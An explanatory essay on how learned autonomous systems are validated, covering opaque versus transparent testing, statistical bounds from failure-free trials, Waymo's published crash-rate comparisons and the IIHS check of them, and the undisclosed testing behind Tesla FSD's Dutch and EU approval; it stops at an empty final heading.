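# Opaque and transparent validation of autonomous systems that learn

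## What validation is and which parts of it can be hidden

Validation means gathering evidence that a system behaves acceptably in the conditions where people will use it. Engineers distinguish it from verification, which means checking a system against its written requirements. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sums up verification as the question "is this system right?" and validation as "is this the right system?" A hospital lift whose doors close too fast for a bed can still meet every line of its specification, in which case it would pass verification but should fail validation.

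The conditions of use make up the system's operating domain. For a self-driving car, this is usually called the operational design domain, and it includes the kinds of road, the speeds and the weather in which the car may drive itself. For a program that reads X-rays, it includes the patients and the scanners. Testers work through the domain using scenarios, which describe situations with their actors and conditions, such as a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. Coverage is the share of the relevant situations that the tests have exercised. The word can also mean the share of the system's internal parts that the tests have exercised.

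Regulators who approve an autonomous car and passengers who ride in it usually depend on tests that other people ran. Validation is transparent when the people who must rely on its result can examine its method and coverage, and opaque when they cannot. The distinction goes back to *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019), an article in the magazine *IEEE Software* about systems that choose their own course of action, especially cars trained on data.

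### Why reading the rules does not work

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. If one rule is to brake for any obstacle within 20 metres, an inspector can find that line and judge whether 20 metres is enough. In a learned system, developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. The braking rule that results depends on all those numbers together, so an inspector cannot find a line that states it.

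*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that people have proved properties of small neural networks mathematically, by analysing their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It adds that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this, so testers have to work from the outside, by putting the system into situations and watching what it does.

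Watching also has a weakness, which Ebert and Weyrich (2019) describe as a dilemma in *Validierung Automatisierter und Autonomer Fahrzeuge*. A tester can run any number of realistic scenarios and still be unable to show that the system behaves correctly. In their example, a car has learned that a white cloud in the background is not an obstacle. Every test with a real cloud supports what it learned, but the car later crashes into a solid obstacle that looks like a cloud. A car had already crashed into a white truck this way. They write that lawmakers do not want to approve a vehicle on such an uncertain basis, and insurers do not want to insure it.

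Haberstock, Löcklin and Weyrich add in *Validierung Autonomer Systeme* that a system with learned parts may behave differently in two runs of the same test. Testing every possible situation once, even if it were possible, would therefore not be enough to validate the system. The system also changes when its maker sends out software updates. A change in one component can cause a malfunction in another, so testers have to test again and decide which tests to repeat.

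All the evidence about a learned system is a sample of its behaviour, and the value of that sample depends on how testers chose it. A company that does not disclose the method and coverage of its tests therefore withholds the information others need to judge its evidence.

### The grid of 2019

Ebert and Weyrich sorted the available techniques into a grid. The horizontal axis shows how transparent the validation is. They define black box as "no insight to the method and coverage" and white box as transparency. The vertical axis runs from manual to automatic techniques. They value automation because engineers can rerun an automatic test after each update with little effort.

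| | White box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | Simulation | Simulation; real-world driving; "intelligent" validation |
| **Manual** | Function tests; fault injection; misuse cases; failure analysis; simulation | Experiments; simulation; real-world driving; penetration and usability tests |

A function test checks each of the system's abilities separately. For a car, these are sensing, deciding and acting, so the tester checks whether the car recognises a pedestrian, whether it then chooses to brake, and whether the brakes respond. Ebert and Weyrich credit the method with covering all three abilities, but note that the whole system may not work well even if each ability does.

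Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a system to see whether it copes. Engineers force extra current into a circuit, vary the voltage or expose a chip to heavy-ion radiation, which can flip bits in its memory. In software, testers feed a program invalid values or corrupted sensor data. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, report from their own practice that software fault injection commonly finds defects that extensive field testing had missed. Many kilometres on the road may never produce a corrupted signal that a tester can produce in a second.

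Failure analysis happens largely on paper. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component could fail and work out what would follow. In a fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In misuse cases, they similarly consider what people might do with the system but should not. All of these methods depend on what the experts can think of, and a learned system can fail in ways that did not occur to them.

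Simulation appears in all four cells of the grid, and its variants differ in how much of the real machine they include. With software in the loop, the car's actual software drives through a simulated city. With hardware in the loop, engineers replace some of the simulated parts with real ones, such as a camera facing a screen that plays traffic videos. With the vehicle in the loop, a person drives a real car across an empty field while watching simulated traffic, so nobody gets hurt if the test goes wrong. Simulation probably fits every cell because a simulator is a place to run tests and doesn't restrict how engineers choose them. An engineer can write one scenario by hand or let a program generate ten thousand, and can record the software's internal signals or only the car's path.

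Real-world driving appears in both black-box cells. In the German article, Ebert and Weyrich explain that the manual kind uses scenarios people have picked so that they can repeat them efficiently, while the automatic kind runs through as wide a variety as possible. No other method comes closer to actual use. It also produces a lot of data, which Ebert and Weyrich put at 100 gigabytes per kilometre for a single stereo camera. They list a comprehensive view and coverage among its strengths, and unclear coverage and mostly redundant test cases among its weaknesses. Coverage can be both broad and unclear, because a fleet that drives for a year meets a great many situations, but its owner may still be unable to state which relevant ones it never met.

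The last entry, intelligent validation, is the one they recommend. They call their own version cognitive testing, and it has four steps:

1. People write down target rules for how the system should behave, taken from traffic law, expert knowledge, the guidelines of ethics committees and simulations. The rules have to be readable, so that others can check them.
2. A program selects critical scenarios from a database and turns them into signals for the system's sensors. A child runs into the road, and the program varies the light.
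3. From the system's reactions, the program extracts the rules that the system appears to follow. These are fuzzy rules, meaning that they hold to a degree and not simply yes or no.
4. The program compares the extracted rules with the target rules, and certification rests on the deviations.

The idea is attractive because it would turn unreadable behaviour into rules that a person can dispute. InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a later version for software developers, acknowledges that such extracted rules are typically hard to understand and that using them for systematic validation remains a challenge. A rule extracted from tested behaviour also only summarises the tests, so applying it to an untested situation is a guess. For example, the car that ignored clouds would have yielded the rule "ignore white shapes against the sky", which agrees with every test that contained a real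 cloud.

Ebert and Weyrich also rated each technique with a plus, a zero or a minus for coverage, effectiveness and efficiency. Only intelligent validation received a plus in all three columns. They were developing such a method themselves, and *Systematic Validation for Automated Driving* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2021), a talk for their project Robo-Test, mentions patents filed since 2019. The ratings are judgements and not very stable, so the grid is more useful as a list of techniques than as a ranking. Fault injection, for example, got a plus for effectiveness in *IEEE Software* and a minus in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019), which came out in a trade journal the same September.

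### Three questions behind the words "black box"

The grid places intelligent validation in the black-box column, where by definition nobody has insight into method or coverage, yet it lists "improved transparency" as the first strength. The 2021 version for InfoQ colours that cell red and declares it the focus, with the aim of running efficient black-box validation to achieve efficiency and transparency. Under the column's own definition, this plan seeks transparency from tests whose method and coverage nobody can see.

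Ebert and Weyrich's German article resolves this difficulty with a different definition. There, black box means that the tester has, or needs, no insight into the software and data under test. That definition is about the system, and a tester who cannot see into a system can still disclose everything about the test. Their black-box column even includes automatic test runs with known functional or situational coverage, which the English definition would rule out. Haberstock and colleagues, from Weyrich's institute, also interpret the axis as the tester's insight into the software.

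The function test shows how much the two meanings can differ. The 2019 grid lists it under white box, but *Testing Software Systems* (Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich, 2022) classifies it as black-box testing. The German article allows both. The name "function test" covers two procedures. In one, the tester follows the test through the code and can measure which branches of the program ran or, more strictly, whether each single condition in a decision has changed the outcome on its own (modified condition/decision coverage). In the other, the tester picks scenarios without looking at the code and learns which functions the test has reached.

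Most of the field uses "white-box" and "black-box" as the German article does. White-box testing draws on knowledge of the system's internal structure, and Corso and colleagues include mathematical proof in it. Black-box testing treats the system as something that turns inputs into outputs, and it includes programs that search a simulator for situations in which the system fails. Neither term implies anything about secrecy. Ebert and colleagues compare cognitive testing to a driving examination, which is a black-box test because the examiner cannot look inside the candidate's head, but the routes and the marking scheme can still be public.

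So the phrase "black box" runs together three questions that have separate answers:

- Can anyone inspect the inside of the system?
- Can the person who relies on the result see how the testers chose, ran and judged the tests?
- Does anyone know what share of the operating domain the tests exercised?

The question about coverage is separate from the question about method. A company may publish every detail of its road tests and still leave the coverage unclear, because the company does not know it either. In that case more disclosure will not help, and somebody has to do more measuring. If the company knows its coverage exactly but keeps it confidential, the passenger is equally ignorant, but disclosure would help.

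Crossing the visibility of the system with the visibility of its validation gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | Opaque validation | Transparent validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque system** | A firm sells a neural network that detects pedestrians and announces only that it passed internal tests. | The firm publishes how it chose the scenarios, which conditions they covered and how often the network failed. Nobody can read the network. |
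| **Inspectable system** | A lift runs on 200 lines of readable code, and its maker keeps the test reports confidential. | The lift's code and its test reports are both open. |

People who call for "transparent AI" often mean moving from the upper row to the lower row, which is difficult for large networks. Moving from the left column to the right requires records and a willingness to show them, but no progress in understanding neural networks.

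Ebert and Weyrich tend to ask for algorithmic transparency and continuous validation together, writing that public confidence depends on both. The two should be kept separate because, as in the upper right cell of the table, someone who cannot follow a single decision of the network may still have good grounds for believing that it rarely fails in rain.

### Visible to whom?

A validation report may be open to a regulator and closed to everyone else, so calling it "transparent" is incomplete without saying to whom. Winfield and colleagues describe *IEEE P7001*, the draft of a technical standard that the IEEE Standards Association later adopted as IEEE 7001-2021. They define transparency as the transfer of honest and relevant information to a stakeholder, in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. The standard has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable), for each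 of five stakeholder groups: users, the wider public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers together with expert witnesses. The association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the groups need transparency for different reasons.

Validation appears mainly on the certifiers' scale. At the lowest level, certifiers must see documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code and everything needed to reproduce the tests, such as metrics and benchmarks. For a learning system, they may also need to know what the training data contains and where it came from. A certifier who has only the maker's documents can find gaps in the argument but cannot repeat the tests to find out whether the results are right.

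The public's scale is different. Its lowest level requires that people can recognise the machine as a machine, and the next levels add warnings and information about the data it records. A product could therefore score high on the certifiers' scale while the public learned nothing about its tests. The five groups do not include outside researchers, who might have the skill to repeat a test and no stake in its outcome.

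Those with the most at stake do not always have the power to ask about validation. Haberstock and colleagues sorted the parties by their interest in easier validation and their influence over it. They rated insurers high on interest and low on influence, and licensing authorities the reverse. They rated consumers low on both, because they thought most consumers were unaware of what validation does. It therefore helps to ask separately, in the cases that follow, what the developer, the regulator, the outside researcher and the public could see.

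### One thousand tests of a warehouse robot

A numerical example shows how much the hidden information can matter. Suppose a company sells a robot that fetches goods in warehouses, and the robot has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. What can a buyer conclude about its failure rate?

Suppose first that the company drew the 1,000 jobs at random from the robot's real work. If the robot fails on a share p of all jobs, its chance of completing n random jobs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule of three therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate when there are no failures in n trials. For the robot, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 jobs without failing.

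The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of it for when a colleague reports a complication rate of zero, and states it for samples of more than 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrest among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but by the rule it could be as high as 3%.

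Assume instead that all 1,000 tests took place on dry floors, in good light, with nobody walking about, and that these conditions make up 60% of the robot's work. The bound of 0.3% then holds only for that 60%. In the untested 40%, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The bound for all the robot's work is therefore 0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 100%, which is about 40%.

A buyer who knows something about robots would guess a failure rate well below 40%, because nobody expects a robot to fail every time the floor is wet. That guess would rest on the buyer's general knowledge, not on the 1,000 tests. Even a million clean runs on dry floors would leave the bound at 40%. But three hundred clean runs drawn at random from the missing conditions would cap the failure rate there at about 1% and bring the overall bound to well under 1%.

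The two assumptions also show why method and coverage are separate questions. If the company sampled jobs at random, the way it drew them is enough to justify the bound, but if it picked the tests by hand, the buyer needs a list of the situations tested and an estimate of how much of the real work they represent. Repeats also matter, because a company that runs 50 hand-picked situations 20 times each gets 1,000 passes but learns about only 50 situations.

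Even the favourable bound assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends two questions whenever a study reports no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting it, and how many patients did the researchers follow for how long? A robot test log that records dropped parcels but not scraped shelves would be like a careless search for side effects. The conclusion also applies only to the version of the software that the company tested, in warehouses like the ones where it tested.

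A buyer who hears only "1,000 tests passed" has none of this information. Both robots passed 1,000 tests, so the buyer cannot tell whether the one for sale has a bound of 0.3% or 40%.

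## Waymo's crash record: published counts and a published method

The calculation for the warehouse robot also applies to cars, with miles in place of jobs. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. By the rule of three, the number of miles n that cars must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher is:

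n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to get there.

The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to record 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that cars are 20% safer than people, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would also need other methods, such as simulation.

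Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars drove these miles after release, as a taxi service. Outsiders cannot inspect the software that makes the cars' decisions, but they can download the crash counts and mileage and read how Waymo compares them with human driving.

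### From a crash report to a crash rate

The crash counts come from reports that companies are legally required to file. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under an instruction called the Standing General Order. According to NHTSA, a company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had certain consequences, including a death, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle or a struck pedestrian or cyclist.

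At first, companies also had to report crashes that caused even the slightest damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, added a minimum amount of property damage for less severe crashes. Many of the reported crashes are still trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph.

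Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo. The company therefore concentrates on crashes with any reported injury, a deployed airbag, or a serious injury or death. For the last group, it requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked, because police statistics also exclude human-driven cars in those situations.

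Waymo then divides the number of its crashed vehicles by its mileage. The human crash rate has to count vehicles too, because counting crashes instead would make Waymo look as much as twice as bad as it is. For example, if two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

The human rate, or benchmark, comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles only and excludes freeways, because Waymo still has few freeway miles. Within a county, crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Waymo therefore divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by its own mileage there, so a cell with a tenth of Waymo's miles gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

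NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers. The NHTSA estimate implies an increase of about 47% (100/68). Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, for which no good estimate of underreporting exists. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities and that its confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

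Four files let other people repeat the work. They contain the miles in each area, a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, the comparisons with the benchmark, and the human and Waymo mileage for each map cell. A researcher can look up any listed crash in the government's database and check whether Waymo put it in the right category.

### The results up to June 2026

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars were in 79% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicted, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company repeated the 79% figure in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

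Later updates show similar reductions. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 170.7 million miles driven by December 2025. Quartz, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, gives a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles by March 2026. By June the reductions were 82% for injury crashes, 82% for airbag crashes and 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

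Readers can work out the June figure for injuries by hand. Waymo states that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicted, a reduction of 82.12%. The predicted number was therefore 841 / 0.8212, or about 1,024 crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 183. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 0.67 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

Chance could have made the count higher or lower. For a count this large, the 95% interval extends about twice the square root of the count in each direction, from roughly 156 to 210 crashes, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The correction for unreported crashes makes a larger difference. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%.

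The crash types help explain Waymo's advantage. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car can avoid entering an intersection when another driver is about to run a red light, but it can do much less about a driver who comes up from behind without braking.

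The same calculation gives three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicted. The 95% interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. The count could omit a case if its police report is missing, because Waymo marks those crashes as "unknown".

Deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have no deaths about 5% of the time, and at most one death about 21% of the time. A single death would therefore leave it unclear whether Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers. For this reason, Waymo publishes no separate death rate.

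The company instead points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but how strong they are as evidence depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduced the crashes.

### A second count by the insurance institute

Quartz also reports that critics complain that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The most important outside check so far is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reclassified the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024.

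Three researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person had been driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, with at least two of the three having to agree. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736.

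Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by then, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The figure is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's, though they adjusted for concealed crashes differently. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for crashes that people conceal, whereas the institute removes from Waymo's count the crashes that people would have concealed. The institute therefore counts only 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with the 0.67 that Waymo now publishes.

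The two sources agree overall but differ on San Francisco. The table shows injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The middle column multiplies Waymo's benchmark by 0.68 to remove its correction for unreported crashes, which makes it comparable with the institute's figure.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | The institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
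| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources' figures are nearly the same, although they cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is more than three times the institute's. Geography probably explains most of the difference. The institute used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city and Waymo weighted the benchmark towards the streets they used most. Waymo's approach better reflects the risk its cars face, but it makes the result depend on how well officials can estimate human mileage in each small part of a city.

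Waymo's advantage generally holds under either benchmark, but its size varies. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and 48% below the institute's human rate, even with no allowance for unreported crashes. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin it found a rate 3% higher than the human one, but based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

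This check was only partly independent. The researchers judged every crash themselves and chose their own benchmark, but they relied on crash descriptions from the companies and mileage from Waymo. An error in that mileage would go unnoticed in both analyses. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo employees on the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of this kind.

### How far to trust the reports

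Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, and Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how much those descriptions leave out. Jang used a language model to classify, from each description, whether the crash would normally have been reported to the police, then compared the results with other fields that companies fill in on the same form. Of the 112 crashes where the form recorded a deployed airbag, the model classified 20 as too minor for a police report, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. The descriptions also influenced how the model classified who hit whom. The contact points on the vehicles showed that the automated car struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

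This is a greater problem for the institute's method than for Waymo's, because Waymo's categories rely mostly on the form's fields. Teoh and colleagues took airbag data from the form, but for other crashes they depended on what the company had chosen to describe. If they missed half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, the true number would be 128 instead of 64, and the rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

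A company could also withhold facts from the regulator. Teoh and colleagues cite Cruise, a Waymo competitor whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. NHTSA later imposed a consent order because Cruise had not fully reported the crash. The duty to report is therefore enforceable, though it works best when someone outside the company has seen the crash.

Jang's study also includes a test that doesn't require mileage data. In two-car rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking car for every struck car. Among rear-end crashes with an injury, a towed vehicle or a deployed airbag, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This supports the view that driverless cars seldom run into other vehicles.

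Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the uncertainty interval barely includes no difference. If Waymo's cars braked so abruptly that people ran into them, the rate should be higher than for human drivers.

### Which drivers, which cars and which software

The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so a machine can do better than the average driver partly because it is never drunk. The average driver is a fair comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, because they will share the roads with average drivers and replace some of them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a stricter benchmark.

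Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It adds that no public source covers taxi and ride-hailing drivers' crashes across a wide range of severities. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, but Waymo had then reported only about one million driverless miles to the state's regulator.

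A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference, but how Waymo compares with careful drivers remains unknown.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so some of their crashes involve a car with no occupants to injure. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. Waymo's reply is sound, because it shows that the cars have fewer hard collisions. Exactly how much of the injury reduction comes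 from empty cars cannot be calculated, because Waymo does not publish how many miles it drives without passengers.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, which could hide a recent deterioration. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data leaves too few crashes in each part.

The published counts allow a rough check of whether Waymo's record got worse over time. A December 2025 copy of its data page lists 111 injury crashes across nine crash types, and the June page lists 167 for the same types. The 56 additional crashes occurred over about 100 million miles, for which the benchmarks predicted about 344. Assuming that Waymo did not revise the earlier counts, injury crashes were 84% below the benchmarks in the first half of 2026 and 83% below them before that. There was no general deterioration, but half a year can include several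 software versions, and a fault in one of them might not show in the average.

### What the published record leaves out

Crash counts include only collisions. If a driverless car blocks a fire engine for three minutes, somebody may die in the fire, but the delay does not affect Waymo's crash rates. Illegally passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing does not affect them either. Waymo notes that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. The data do not include cases in which a stopped Waymo forces an ambulance to turn round.

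The comparison also excludes some collisions. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and two other cars swerve into each other, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it leaves the crash out of its rates because nothing touched its own car. Although this is consistent with how police count human crashes, anyone interested in the total harm would need to look at those reports separately.

Measuring these effects would require other records, such as a log of every delay to an emergency vehicle, along with the miles driven, to calculate a rate. Crash data from more miles of Waymo driving would not provide this information.

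Waymo also publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that without mileage, nobody can tell how often other companies' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes of Cruise vehicles and ten of vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either. They want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, and they warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

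The largest gap in Waymo's published data is testing before release. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration of its software and hardware against acceptance criteria, and it refers readers to a paper on those criteria. It also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. But the downloadable files contain only mileage and crash data from the road. They do not show which scenarios a particular version was tested on before release or how often it failed them.

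Waymo argues that its good road record also supports confidence in the process that approved the cars. This is reasonable up to a point, since that process has approved many versions and the fleet has done well. But the argument depends on the process working equally well for a large software change or for a city with snow, and neither Waymo's record nor its benchmark includes snow. The first passengers in a snowy city will have to rely on tests whose results they cannot see.

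## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in Europe: an approval whose tests are withheld

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system from the US carmaker Tesla. It steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and in cities, using eight cameras and a neural network. Tesla explains in *Article 39*, its online collection of evidence for European regulators, that the network learned to imitate good human driving. A person must always watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. A European approval of FSD therefore covers a car with an attentive driver, not a driverless car like Waymo's. In October 2026, after complaints from Germany's transport ministry, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

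### From the Dutch approval to the EU vote

Carmakers need an authority's approval to release a driver-assistance system in Europe, but not in the United States. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. International rules did not allow some of what FSD does, such as deciding to change lanes in a city while the driver's hands are off the wheel, so Tesla asked for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation. This article allows new technology that breaks existing rules if the maker can show that it is at least as safe. The approval at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states may then recognise it individually, and a committee of all 27 votes on extending it to the whole EU.

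RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after examining it for more than 18 months. In its announcement, RDW said the system's strict driver monitoring made it "safer than other driver assistance systems", but gave no data. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions, published as *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked whether RDW had tested the system at night, how well the system notices a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had dealt with US investigations into FSD running red lights.

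In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators US statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that these statistics had "played no part" in the approval. He refused to reopen the case but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with members of parliament (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

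RDW then gave some figures in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It did not say how it had judged the runs or how many had gone wrong. It also described FSD as "at least as safe as" other assistance systems, a weaker claim than it made in April.

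By August, Reuters had obtained emails between Tesla and RDW through a public-records request. Its article *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes one from April 2025 in which a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document. The employee wrote that Tesla could not provide more information until the matter was clear. RDW answered that manufacturers can always request an exemption from disclosure.

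UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* reports that, in further correspondence in October, Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work and wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present. RDW proposed watching part of the testing remotely and agreed to tell Tesla about specific tests in advance.

Eleven other countries have recognised the Dutch approval: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia (Cook, *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*). *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, found that regulators elsewhere were relying heavily on the Dutch research. The twelve countries' decisions should therefore not be counted as separate validations,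 and an error in the Dutch research could affect every country on the list.

The committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Germany is in favour and France is against the system in its present form. If the committee rejects the system, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with every national approval based on it.

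RDW originally approved a version of FSD that drivers could set to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's Transport Administration and the French government objected, Tesla reached a compromise with Germany, and RDW then approved a cap of 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Other governments could dispute this setting because anyone with the car can see it, but outsiders cannot dispute RDW's test results in the same way because they are withheld.

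### How airbags and tow trucks made FSD "ten times safer"

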